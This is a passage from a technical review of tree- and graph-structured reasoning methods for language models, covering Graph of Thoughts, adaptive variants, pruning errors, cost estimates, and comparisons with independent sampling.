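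On lists of 128 numbers, the graph had a median error about 62% lower than the wider tree's and cost over 31% less. Its advantage over the deeper tree grew with the length of the list: the reduction in median error was negligible at 32 numbers, about 61% at 64 and about 69% at 128. At 64 numbers, the graph's median error was also about 65% lower than with chain of thought and 83% lower than with direct answers, but both of those methods cost much less.

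The other tasks follow the same pattern of splitting and merging:

- **Set intersection.** The model finds the elements that two sets of 32, 64 or 128 elements have in common. The program splits one set, has the model compare each piece with the other set, and combines the results. The score counts missing, wrong and duplicate elements.
- **Keyword counting.** The model counts how often each country appears in a text, passage by passage, and then adds up the counts. The score is the total difference from the correct counts.
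- **Document merging.** The model combines overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one. It also does the scoring, rating each result from 0 to 10 for lack of repetition and for how much information it retains.

The team reports better results than all the baselines and lower costs than the wider tree across these tasks.

### How much comes from the graph

The comparison with trees mixes two differences, splitting the list and merging the sorted parts. In Fricke and colleagues' account of the tree version, the model sorts the entire list several times, the program keeps the best attempt, and the model then repeatedly tries to fix its mistakes. The tree version never splits the list, so GPT-3.5 always faces the full-length problem, which it handles badly. The negligible gain at 32 numbers also suggests that splitting accounts for much of the improvement on longer lists, since short lists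 benefit less from being split. A fairer test would give both methods the same parts, or have ordinary code merge them. The 2023 paper also omits its self-consistency results, on the grounds that they added no relevant insight.

The evaluator is just as important. To compute the sorting score, a program must count how often each digit occurs in the input, and with those counts it could sort the list itself by writing each digit that many times. The scores for set intersection and keyword counting also compare a thought with the correct result. Users with a real problem rarely have such a score, and those who do may not need the language model.

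An exact score can raise the success rate substantially, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model sorts each of eight parts correctly 60% of the time, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per part, it sorts all eight correctly in 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of runs. With five attempts per part and an evaluator that always recognizes a correct one, it sorts each part correctly 99% of the time and all eight in about 92% of runs. If the evaluator chose at random, the success rate would stay at about 1.7%.

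Document merging is the only one of the four tasks without an exact score, and the graph's advantage there is less clear. In *Position*, a review of how graphs can help language models, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the best score for the tree (7.72), followed by the graph (7.56) and chain of thought (6.52). The graph used about 27,700 tokens, roughly half as many as the tree but nearly nine times as many as the chain.

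Fricke and colleagues reran the 128-number sorting test on 50 lists, again with a GPT-3.5 model. The graph averaged 12.7 mistakes per list at a cost of 5.0 cents, and the tree averaged 18.4 at 15.9 cents. The graph therefore made 31% fewer mistakes and cost 69% less. This is a smaller gain in quality and a larger saving than in the 2023 result, though the 2023 figure used medians rather than averages. Automatic tuning of settings such as the number of attempts reduced the averages only slightly, to 12.1 and 18.2 mistakes, on a task that a few lines of code perform perfectly.

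Besta and colleagues recommend the method for problems that divide naturally into smaller ones whose solutions can be merged. They advise dividing the problem until the model can usually solve each part with a single prompt. Finer splits require more calls, which repeat more instructions and examples. In keyword counting, the team reduced this overhead by shortening the examples along with the passages.

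Graph of Thoughts does much worse on puzzles that do not divide this way. In *Everything of Thoughts*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a graph baseline with GPT-4 on 137 Game of 24 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 10.95% with the graph, barely more than the 10.22% it solved by answering directly, and 60.58% with a tree that kept three nodes per level. Each step in this game uses up numbers that later steps then cannot use, so the puzzle has no independent parts to merge.

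However, Ding and colleagues' graph kept only the top candidate and made 7 model calls per game, compared with about 40 for the tree. On the Pocket Cube, a 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube, the graph with GPT-4 solved nearly as many puzzles as the tree (18.0% against 19.6%) while making about 9 calls instead of 57. With GPT-3.5, the graph solved only 1.6%, against 17.5% for the tree.

### Letting a model choose the operations

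To write a fixed Graph of Operations, someone must already know how to solve that type of problem. Later systems try to remove this requirement by having a model choose the operations during the run.

*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two roles, both played by the same language model. The *policy agent* reads a text description of the graph and a history of past actions, then selects an operation and the thoughts to apply it to. The available operations are splitting a problem, solving a part, refining a solution, merging solutions and deleting thoughts. The *reasoning agent* carries out the chosen operation. Because the policy agent's choices vary from call to call, the program calls it five times at each step and follows the most common choice.

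On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests, ARIES solved 89.0% using Llama 3.1 405B. A single direct call solved 77.4%, while three fixed graphs, tuned with different amounts of effort, solved between 60.1% and 67.5%. Perhaps dividing short functions that the model could write in one go introduced errors. The tuning also rewarded low cost, not just accuracy, so the fixed graphs were less accurate than they could have been.

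Part of ARIES's 11.6-point lead over the direct call probably comes from running the tests and revising code that fails, which a single call cannot do. The reported average of 5.3 model calls per problem probably excludes the policy agent's calls, since five votes before each operation would use up nearly all of them on one decision.

On sorting, the results reversed as the lists grew. The table gives the average error score for the same model:

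| Numbers in the list | One direct call | Best of the three fixed graphs | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 | 32.74 |

Longer lists need more merges, and operations involving merges accounted for 86% of the policy agent's errors at 64 numbers and 68% at 128. In fixed graphs on 32-number lists, the model merged correctly 60% of the time and repaired a faulty list only 12% of the time, but merging always succeeded for set intersection and code. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, performed poorly as the policy agent even on short lists, with an average error of 1.29 compared with 0.73 for the best fixed graph.

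In the ARIES tests, one direct call to a stronger model did about as well on 128 numbers as the best fixed graph, which had taken 4,888 calls to tune. The 2023 graph had its largest advantage at this length. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed graphs because the tuning favored ones that use fewer calls, but it still suggests that the length at which splitting helps depends on the model.

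In *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues, 2025), the model builds the graph as it works, without operations prepared for the particular task. It first writes a layer of up to three thoughts, each a subproblem to investigate. It answers a thought directly unless it judges the thought complex, in which case it starts a nested graph whose final answer becomes the answer to that thought. When a layer is complete, the model writes the next one and states which earlier thoughts each new thought depends on. The tests allowed three layers per graph and one level of nesting.

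This design saves compute by choosing which thoughts to explore further, not by discarding any. If a thought is wrongly judged simple, the model never explores it further, which resembles a pruning error, but the thought's short answer still feeds into later layers.

Pandey and colleagues' most widely cited gain is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. With the answer options shuffled, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 49.5% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.4% to 57.6% for GPT-4o. Without shuffling, the first option is always correct, and GPT-4o mini improved only from 54.6% to 55.1%. The team suspects the model is biased towards the first option, which would inflate the direct score and leave less room for improvement.

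On questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, the result depends on how answers are scored. With the method, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HybridQA, which mixes tables and text, rose from 68% to 84% when a model judged whether answers had the right meaning, but fell from 55% to 45% when answers had to match the reference word for word. Differently worded answers may explain the fall, but the gain then depends on a language model's judgment. On the 20 hardest Game of 24 puzzles, the method solved 10, compared with 2 for direct answers and 4 for chain of thought. On crosswords, it got 11.1% of words right, about the same as the 11.0% for a simpler method that kept revising one line of reasoning. The experiments did not compare the method with repeated sampling with similar compute.

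Pandey and colleagues also warn that a system that repeatedly processes its own output can amplify mistakes or even nonsense. Aggregation increases this risk because one wrong thought can become part of several later ones.

*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (Riesen and von Niederhäusern, 2026), a successor, uses a small trained network instead of a language model to choose operations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents that build the plan one layer at a time. At each step, an agent can add a layer of one operation, remove the last layer, or stop. To avoid paying for a huge number of model calls, the researchers measured how often GPT-3.5 succeeded at each operation for inputs of different sizes, using 100 attempts per size. They then trained the agents on a simulation that succeeded and failed at those rates.

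Across five tasks, including sorting, set intersection and document merging, the agents solved 94% of problems of the sizes they had trained on, and 75% on average when the test included larger problems. They learned to split larger inputs more, even those larger than any in training, but results on those varied considerably between training runs. Doubling the training time made performance collapse on several tasks.

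These success rates come from the simulation, which treats every attempt as independent, but real models may repeat the same mistake on the same input. The agent also receives feedback on whether the last result was correct. In tasks such as adding up a list, this feedback comes from code that computes the exact answer. The work therefore shows that a program can learn when to split a problem if it has a reliable evaluator, but it doesn't show how to obtain one.

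### Pruning when thoughts depend on each other

In a tree, pruning a node leaves the other branches unaffected because they are alternatives. In a graph, some thoughts are alternatives and others are parts of the same solution, so pruning has to distinguish between them. In the sorting example, the program can safely discard 1, 3, 7 because it still has a correct version of the first half. But if it discards every version of the second half, the merged list can contain only four of the eight digits.

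A false prune can therefore happen even when the program keeps many excellent thoughts. If it keeps a usable version of each part 95% of the time, independently, it has usable versions of all eight parts in only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of runs. The sorting score would reveal the missing digits, but in an essay or a legal document there may be no sign that a part is missing.

Scoring thoughts separately can also cause the program to discard useful ones, because a thought's value depends on what it will be combined with. A draft contract that repeats itself and omits several clauses deserves a low score. But if it is the only draft that includes an important exception, discarding it harms the merged document more than discarding a second copy of the best draft would. Selecting the highest-scoring drafts also tends to keep ones that are similar to each other.

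The effect of removing a thought also depends on when the program does it. Before the model has used the thought, removing it leaves the next merge with one input fewer. Once the model has merged it into another thought, its content survives there. The deletion operation in ARIES removes the chosen thoughts and all edges attached to them, but it cannot take a wrong number out of a list that the model has already merged. To correct the error, the program would have to trace every later thought that drew on the wrong one and discard or regenerate it. Besta and colleagues' framework permits removals but leaves the user to keep the graph consistent.

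Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2024), in *On the Diagram of Thought*, propose a stricter rule. A single model writes proposals, criticizes them and summarizes the result, while a simple checker ensures that it records the dependencies in a valid format. A proposal that fails criticism cannot enter the summary. A chain of support that passes through a rejected proposal does not count unless the model separately establishes a direct link between the accepted proposals on each side. This prevents a conclusion from resting on a rejected premise, but it also discards conclusions that happen to be true, and a mistaken criticism can invalidate a whole line of argument.

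In Fricke and colleagues' system, the plan can change during the run and operations can run in parallel, so the system limits what each operation may alter. An operation may remove planned operations that can be reached only through it, but not those that also depend on other work. A program that abandons one part can therefore cancel the steps that serve only that part, but it cannot simply cancel a merge that other parts also need. Pruning a thought therefore saves less when the thought shares most of its later steps with others.

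The same problem arises inside the long chains of reasoning models, where a later step may use a result from much earlier. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to convert such a chain into a graph before pruning it. The model adds each passage as a new node or merges it into an existing one. A node must contain something that later reasoning can use, such as a conclusion or a new constraint, so routine calculations do not get their own nodes. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) instead trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph from the start, with each step naming the earlier steps it depends on. A program can use these dependencies to distinguish a repeated check that nothing else uses from a result that the rest of the solution needs. However, the program relies on the dependencies being recorded correctly,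 and a single missing edge can make an essential step look redundant.

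## Theory: how cost and pruning errors grow with the search

The shape of the tree or graph determines the number of model calls, so a user can estimate the cost of a search before running it. The user can also estimate how often pruning will remove the right answer, but that estimate depends on assumptions about the evaluator that are harder to check.

### Counting nodes and calls

If every node has k children and the program prunes nothing, a tree of depth T contains this many nodes below the root:

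k + k² + … + kᵀ

With k = 5, that is 155 nodes at depth 3 and about 12.2 million at depth 10. A beam search extends at most b nodes at each level after the first, so it generates at most

k + (T − 1)bk

nodes. With k = 5 and b = 5, the total is 55 at depth 3 and 230 at depth 10, so the cost now grows in proportion to the depth. Scoring adds to this. If the evaluator scores each node v times, it makes v calls per node, or up to 690 calls for 230 nodes at v = 3.

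Only some pruning rules limit growth in this way. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* compares a beam, which limits the total number of nodes kept at each level, with a rule that keeps the best few children of each node. Under the per-node rule, the tree still grows exponentially. For example, keeping two of every node's five children leaves 1,024 nodes at the tenth level. A score threshold doesn't limit how many nodes are kept.

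The three steps of the Game of 24 have up to 36, 18 and 6 options, so the full tree has up to 36 + 36 × 18 + 36 × 18 × 6 = 4,572 nodes. A beam of five generates at most 36 + 5 × 18 + 5 × 6 = 156 nodes, or up to 468 scorings when the evaluator labels each node three times. The real searches were smaller because GPT-4 did not list every legal step. Davidson and colleagues put the figure at about 70 nodes per game, or roughly 210 scorings. They also count one generating call per node, but GPT-4 listed several steps in each response, so about 11 generating calls would have been enough (one for the root and one for each of the five nodes kept after each of the first two steps).

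Calls also read more text at deeper levels. If the instructions take p tokens and each thought takes s tokens, a call that scores a node at level t reads about p + ts tokens. Over T levels, with one call per level, the instructions add up to pT tokens and the thoughts to sT(T + 1)/2, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the thought tokens. In the Game of 24, the thoughts are so short that the repeated instructions make up most of the text read. In a 20-step derivation with 100 tokens per step, one call per level would read 21,000 tokens of thoughts in total, although the derivation itself is only 2,000 tokens long. Software can avoid some of this work by storing earlier computations.

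Duplicate nodes also add to the count. If a solution contains five independent steps, the model can write them in 120 orders. Classical search programs detect such repetition by comparing positions. When the nodes are passages of text, two may describe the same position in different words, and *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* lists reliable duplicate detection as an open problem.

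A search can use fewer model calls without pruning. In *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), the prompt contains worked examples of a depth-first search, and the model runs a similar search within its response. On the Game of 24, this method used fewer prompt and generated tokens than Tree of Thoughts. It also introduced a new kind of error, in which the model reached a solution but failed to identify it and kept searching.

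A more basic objection is that an ordinary program can generate all 4,572 nodes of a game in a fraction of a second without calling a language model. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had a language model write code for two components, one that lists the legal next steps from a position and one that recognizes a solution, and used a conventional search algorithm for the rest. Across whole datasets for four kinds of search problem, this took a few model calls in total and solved every instance, while methods that call a model at each node needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer.

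VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive* gives figures for the Game of 24. The earlier approach called GPT-4 about 100,000 times for 1,362 puzzles, or about 73 calls per puzzle. An automated version of Katz's method needed an average of 2.2 calls to produce the code, and a breadth-first search using that code solved all the puzzles in under two seconds. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025), describes this version, which replaces a person's feedback on the model's code with unit tests and reached 100% accuracy with models of various sizes.

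Katz and colleagues also compared the methods on two standard properties of search algorithms. A *sound* algorithm returns only correct solutions, and a *complete* one finds a solution whenever one exists. Tree of Thoughts can be sound if a program checks the final answer. It is not complete, because the model may fail to propose a necessary step or the search may prune the branch that needs it. Generated code can have both properties, but only where someone can state the legal steps and the goal exactly. No such code exists for listing the legal next sentences of an essay or the useful next steps of a proof. A tree of model calls has a clearer purpose on these problems, but its evaluator is also least reliable on them.

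### Latency and volume

Calls that run in parallel take less time than the same number run in sequence. Besta and colleagues therefore compare methods by *latency*, the number of thoughts the model must write one after another to reach the final one. They weigh latency against *volume*, the number of earlier thoughts with a path to the final thought in the graph. They give every method the same total number of thoughts, N, and assume that each thought takes the same fixed time.

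| Method | Latency | Volume | Latency for N = 64, k = 4 | Volume for N = 64, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N | 64 | 64 |
| k independent chains | N/k | N/k | 16 | 16 |
| Tree | logₖ N | at most proportional to logₖ N | 3 | about 3 |
| Graph | logₖ N | N | 3 | 64 |

A tree is fast because its branches grow in parallel, but only the thoughts on the path to its final thought can influence it. The graph in this comparison branches like a tree and then merges through a mirror image of that tree, so every earlier thought leads to the final one.

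The table ignores constant factors. A four-way tree that spreads to 64 leaves and merges again has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 106 thoughts, but the last is six steps from the first, so the search is still far quicker than a chain of 106. The assumption that each thought takes equal time is less realistic. When a graph sorts 128 numbers, the last merge must output all 128, as many as a direct answer would. The table also leaves out the evaluator, although a search that prunes must score each level before starting the next.

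A more important limitation is that volume counts every thought that could have influenced the answer, whether or not it did. In a single chain, every earlier line counts, including lines that the model ignored and lines that misled it. With pruning, volume can also leave out thoughts that did influence the answer. If the model makes five attempts at each of eight parts and the program keeps the best attempt at each, 32 of the 40 attempts have no path to the final list and do not count, even though the comparison with them determined which attempts the model merged. A high volume means that both information and errors from many thoughts can reach the answer.

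### The two kinds of pruning error

An evaluator can reject a good branch, which loses the answer, or accept a bad one, which wastes compute. Both kinds of error build up as the search gets deeper, but in different ways.

Let e be the chance that pruning at one step is a false prune, given that a good branch has survived so far. If e is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, then the chance that a good path survives all T steps is

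(1 − e)ᵀ

| False prunes per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

An evaluator good enough for the three steps of the Game of 24 may therefore be useless for a long proof. For the correct branch to have a 90% chance of surviving 20 steps, the per-step error rate e can be at most about 0.5%. These survival chances are upper limits on the success rate, because the generator may also fail to propose the right step.

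The formula assumes that errors are independent, but evaluators probably make most of their mistakes on certain problems, where they misunderstand something that recurs at every step. Suppose e is 0% on half of the problems and 10% on the other half. The average is still 5%, but 56% of good paths now survive 20 steps instead of 36%. On the harder half, only 12% survive. A user who measures e on a mixed set of problems and applies the formula would be too pessimistic about the set as a whole and far too optimistic about its hardest problems.

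Pruning is less likely to remove every good branch when a problem has several. If there are three, and the evaluator has an independent 30% chance of rejecting each, it rejects all three only 2.7% of the time. In practice the branches often resemble each other, so an evaluator that wrongly rejects one is likely to reject the others too.

Some checks never prune a good branch (e = 0), so the good path survives to any depth. For example, a Sudoku board that already breaks a rule cannot lead to a solution, so a program can safely drop it. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* calls such a check a state validator. The only errors it can make are failures to prune bad branches.

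Let q be the chance that the evaluator keeps a bad child. A bad node has k children, all of them bad, so on average it leaves kq surviving descendants at the next level and (kq)ᵗ after t levels. This number shrinks only if kq is below 1. With k = 5, the evaluator must reject more than 80% of bad children. With the 36 first steps of the Game of 24, it would have to reject more than 97% if the tree kept branching at that rate.

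Below that point, the waste is small. If k = 5 and q = 10%, kq is 0.5, and each bad node that pruning misses leads to one more kept node in total, on average, however deep the tree is. If q rises to 40%, kq is 2, and a bad node kept at the first level has an average of 512 surviving descendants at the tenth.

Changing the pruning threshold usually reduces one error by increasing the other. In a ten-step problem with k = 5, a strict threshold with e = 5% and q = 10% keeps the search small but prunes the good path 40% of the time. A lenient threshold with e = 1% and q = 40% prunes it only 10% of the time but lets the bad branches double at every level. Reducing both errors requires a better evaluator or a better way of using its scores.

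A beam limits growth by keeping at most b nodes per level. Whether it wrongly prunes a good node then depends on how many bad nodes score higher, as well as on the good node's own score, and there are more such bad nodes when k is large. Widening the beam lowers e but increases compute in proportion to b.

### What stopping parallel chains saves

The calculation is simpler for parallel chains, because they do not branch. Suppose that a program starts n chains of equal length, checks them all at a fraction f of that length, and lets a share g continue. Every chain costs f up to the check, and the share g goes on to cost a further 1 − f each. Relative to finishing every chain, the cost is

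f + g(1 − f) + c

where c is the cost of checking, measured on the same scale. With a check at 20% of the length and a quarter of the chains kept, the chains cost 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the full amount. The saving is 60%, less the cost of checking.

This formula does not include the signal's quality, so a program that kept a quarter of the chains at random would save just as much. A reported saving of 60% therefore reflects the schedule of the checks. Judging the signal requires measuring the accuracy of the final answers.

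A pruned search uses at least a fraction f of the tokens an unpruned search would use, so a check at the halfway point saves at most half. Pruning saves tokens only if c is less than (1 − f)(1 − g). A check that generates 500 tokens adds 5% to the token use of a 10,000-token chain, but it would double that of a 500-token chain.

The user could have spent the same money on fewer chains and finished them all. In the example, starting 64 chains and pruning them to 16 costs as much as 25.6 complete chains, not counting the cost of checking. The 16 survivors must therefore be more useful than 25 or 26 random chains. If the aim is to have at least one right answer among the survivors, and each chain independently has a 10% chance of being right, the survivors match the larger random group only if each has about a 15.5% chance. A signal that raised the chance from 10% to 13% would be informative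 but not worth using on this schedule.

Because real chains differ in length, the signal can affect the saving. Stopping weak chains saves more than the formula predicts if they tend to run long, and less if they tend to end early. A program that uses a score threshold does not fix g in advance, so its saving will also vary from question to question.

### Why scoring again may not make pruning safe

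Averaging repeated scores reduces an evaluator's random errors, but not those that recur every time, such as GPT-4's mistake about "agend".

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out in *PAC-CF* how far such errors limit safe pruning. In their model, the evaluator's expected score for a branch may differ from the branch's true value by up to B, the bound on its bias (L in the paper), and each score also contains random noise. After n scorings, the average lies within u(n) + B of the true value with high probability. Repeated scoring shrinks the noise term u(n) towards zero but doesn't reduce B.

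The safe rule is to delete a branch only when its highest plausible value is more than a chosen tolerance ε below the lowest plausible value of some other branch. If this rule fails with probability at most δ, the deletion is "probably approximately correct" (the PAC in the title), meaning that, with high probability, no branch within ε of the best is deleted at that step.

The cost of this safety follows in two stages. Assume that the noise has been averaged away.

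1. The evaluator may overrate the worse branch by B and underrate the better one by B. A true gap of Δ then appears as Δ − 2B.
2. The program does not know which way the bias runs, so it must allow for the opposite case too. It deletes only when the observed gap exceeds 2B + ε.

Deletion is therefore guaranteed only when Δ − 2B is more than 2B + ε, that is, when

Δ > 4B + ε

If the true gap between a branch and the best one is 4B + ε or less, no number of repeated scorings can guarantee that the program can certify the deletion. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, an evaluator with a bias of up to B = 0.2 can reliably prune only branches more than 0.8 worse than the best. For gaps above the limit, the number of scorings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving that distance takes about four times as many.

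This limit applies to this particular rule, and a better rule might delete branches safely at smaller gaps. Qian and colleagues' proof that no rule can do so covers only gaps above ε and no larger than 2B. Suppose that two branches are worth 60 and 50 and the bias can be as large as 5. The evaluator may underrate the better branch and overrate the worse one so that both average 55. If the values and biases were swapped, the scores would look exactly the same, so no method could tell from scores alone which branch is better. For gaps between 2B and 4B + ε, the theory neither guarantees safe deletion nor rules it out.

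Qian and colleagues illustrate the danger with a Game of 24 puzzle, 4, 7, 8, 8. The evaluator scores three possible first steps several times, with these averages:

| First step | Numbers left | Average score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | no |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | no |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | yes, 4 × (7 − 1) |

A program that keeps the top two deletes the only one of the three branches that leads to a solution. Another good opening, 8 − 7 = 1, leaves 1, 4 and 8, but it is not among these candidates. A bias of 3 points could account for the whole difference between 82 and 76, so a program that allowed for such a bias would keep all three branches.

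Qian and colleagues' practical method prunes branches by their distance from the leader instead of by rank, using a margin set from trial runs. A margin of at least 6 points keeps the good branch, but it also keeps the two useless ones. More generally, the theorem implies that a search whose evaluator has a large bias must either keep most of its branches or delete some without a guarantee.

The theorem covers one pruning decision at a time, on a fixed set of candidates. It requires a known upper limit on the bias, and nobody knows that limit for a language model on a new kind of problem. Its worst case may also be rare, since an evaluator that scores every branch too high by the same amount has a large bias but still ranks the branches correctly.

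### Proofs that compare search with independent sampling

With a perfect evaluator, the advantage of search over independent chains can be exponential. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* proves this with an example in which a solution needs n correct steps in a row. At each step, the model continues correctly half of the time and otherwise enters a dead end. An independent chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so at least one of k chains succeeds with probability at most k/2ⁿ. A program that recognizes each dead end and retries the step needs two attempts per step on average, or 2n in total. For n = 20, the program generates 40 steps on average, while independent sampling needs an average of more than a million chains.

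The paper also identifies the best possible strategy for any problem of this form. The program keeps only the node with the lowest expected number of remaining steps. It generates a child from that node, moves to the child if its expected number is lower, and otherwise discards the child and tries again. The resulting tree is a single path with discarded leaves attached, which explains the caterpillar in the title. So when the expected numbers are exact, pruning to a single node is best, and a wider beam has no advantage.

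Exact values are unrealistic, so the paper considers two kinds of error. If each scoring adds fresh random noise of a particular form, a program can score nodes repeatedly and reach the solution in a number of steps polynomial in the optimum, even when scoring a node takes as much computation as generating one. If the errors can follow the worst possible pattern, no efficient strategy exists in general, even when every estimate is within a small percentage of the true value. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' result that averaging removes noise but leaves bias.

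The example strongly favours search because a chain in it can never recover from a wrong step, while a reasoning model sometimes can. If the model corrected most of its own errors, independent chains would succeed far more often than 1 in 2ⁿ, and retrying each step would help much less.

A weaker guarantee needs neither an evaluator nor pruning. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* describes systems that use Levin tree search, which always extends the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. The probability of a node is the model's own probability of writing all the thoughts on its path. If a solution has depth T and probability p, the search extends at most T/p nodes before reaching it. The reasoning is short:

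1. Moving down a path increases the depth and lowers the probability, so the ratio always rises. Every node that the search extends before the solution therefore has a ratio of at most T/p.
2. This means that a node at depth d has a probability of at least dp/T.
3. The ends of the explored branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Their depths therefore add up to at most T/p.
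4. Every extended node below the root lies on the way to one of these ends, so there are no more than T/p of them.

A three-step solution with a probability of 1% thus takes at most 300 extensions. Independent sampling would need an average of 100 three-step chains, which is also 300 steps. The proof therefore guarantees only that the search takes no more steps than sampling does on average. It may take far fewer, since it never generates the same beginning twice. But each extension must list all the plausible next thoughts with their probabilities, which takes more computation than sampling one of them, and the guarantee fails if the generator leaves out a step that the solution needs.

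*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that prunes. The search works token by token and ranks partial answers by the model's own probability, which it estimates by sampling N next tokens from each partial answer. A separate reward model scores only the finished answers. The key quantity is the *coverage* C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the correct next token. If that probability is 1%, C = 100.

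Their first result is a case in which plain beam search loses the correct answer at least half of the time if N is at most C²/16. With C = 100, even 625 samples for every partial answer are not enough. The errors arise because the program estimates probabilities from samples. If a token with a true probability of one in a million turns up once in 625 draws, its estimated probability is 1,600 times too high. A large vocabulary contains many such tokens, and if a few of them are drawn, they can push the correct branch out of the beam.

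He and colleagues fix this by discarding all tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold before ranking the rest. The number of samples that suffices then grows nearly in proportion to C instead of C², if the answer's length, the required accuracy and the correct path's lead stay fixed.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions. The reward model's error must be limited, both on average and on the best answer. There must be exactly one best answer. At every point, the average log-probability of the correct beginning must exceed that of any other beginning of the same length by at least a fixed margin.

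Under these assumptions, beam search has a large advantage over best-of-N on long answers. If the correct token has a probability of one half at each of 20 positions, best-of-N must draw about a million answers to include the correct one, because the probabilities multiply. Beam search handles each position separately, and the work in its main search grows only polynomially with the answer's length. A version without the reward model needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the length. With a reward model, the quality of the result still depends on that model's error multiplied by a coefficient for the coverage of the whole path, so a good search does not make up for a bad final choice.

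The third assumption is very strong, however, because it implies that the correct token is the most probable one at every position along the correct path. A program that could read the model's probabilities would therefore find the answer without a beam, by always taking the most probable token. The problem is not trivial in the setting of He and colleagues because they assume that the program can only draw samples. The guarantee does not cover questions where the model's most probable token is wrong at some position, and those are the questions people usually use search for.

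The assumption also can't be dropped. He and colleagues construct a case without it in which a beam of width one loses the best answer at least three times out of four, however many samples the program draws. More samples only make the estimates of the model's probabilities more precise, and in this case even the exact probabilities point to the wrong branch.

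## Comparisons with independent sampling at similar cost

A tree is worth using only if it beats as many independent chains as the same budget allows. Comparing it with a single chain exaggerates its benefit. In the 2023 Game of 24 tests with GPT-4, the tree's lead over chain of thought shrank from 70 percentage points to 25 when chain of thought had 100 attempts at each game instead of one.

### What counts as the same budget

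Most ways of matching budgets favour one method over the other. Matching the number of model calls favours independent chains, because each call produces a whole solution, while a call in a tree produces a few steps or a score. Counting nodes treats a three-word equation and a full paragraph as equal. Counting only generated tokens favours the tree, since it leaves out the tree's repeated prompts. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work runs in parallel.

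In their survey, Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report generation, scoring, verification and elapsed time separately. They approximate the total compute as

2 · P_gen · T_gen + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

where P is the number of parameters in a model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the cost of any outside check. A 7-billion-parameter generator that writes 10,000 tokens needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A scorer of the same size that reads each token once needs as many again, and a count of generated tokens misses all of them.

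*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared older strategies by price, total tokens and number of calls, allowing about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question on five sets of questions. At equal budgets, self-consistency usually beat the more elaborate methods of having several copies of a model debate and having a model criticize its answer and try again.

Tree of Thoughts beat independent sampling only with a strong model. On the Game of 24, it did much better than self-consistency with GPT-4 but much worse with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, 100 games cost $159.87, more than twice the price per game that Yao and colleagues reported, and Tree of Thoughts solved 76%. Switching the evaluator to GPT-3.5 cut the cost to $33.53, and it still solved 72%. Pruning thoughts at random reduced accuracy steeply, so even the weaker evaluator was useful.

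Self-consistency is a poor rival in this game, however, because more chains cannot rescue a vote in which a wrong answer is the most common. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove a limit on such votes. If the right answer has probability p₁ and some wrong answer has a higher probability p₂, a majority vote over N chains is right with probability at most

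e^(−N(√p₂ − √p₁)²)

For example, if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote succeeds at most 71% of the time with 10 chains and at most 3% with 100. If the right answer is the most common, the chance of success approaches 100% as chains are added. Where a program can check finished answers, the fair comparison is therefore with *coverage*, the share of problems on which at least one chain is right, rather than with a vote.

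### A test on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared tree search with best-of-N on 23 sets of mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school questions to the AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialized in mathematics, generated the text, and its companion process reward model scored it.

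Best-of-8 ranked the complete chains by the score of their last step. Beam search sampled six next steps from each of four partial solutions and kept the four results with the highest total scores. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions. Greedy best-first search extended the highest-scoring unfinished node anywhere in the tree. A simpler greedy search sampled six next steps and kept only the best.

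| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens (millions) | p-value against best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 | |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 | 0.189 |
| Greedy search | 71.6% | 56 | 0.043 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 0.987 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | below 0.001 |

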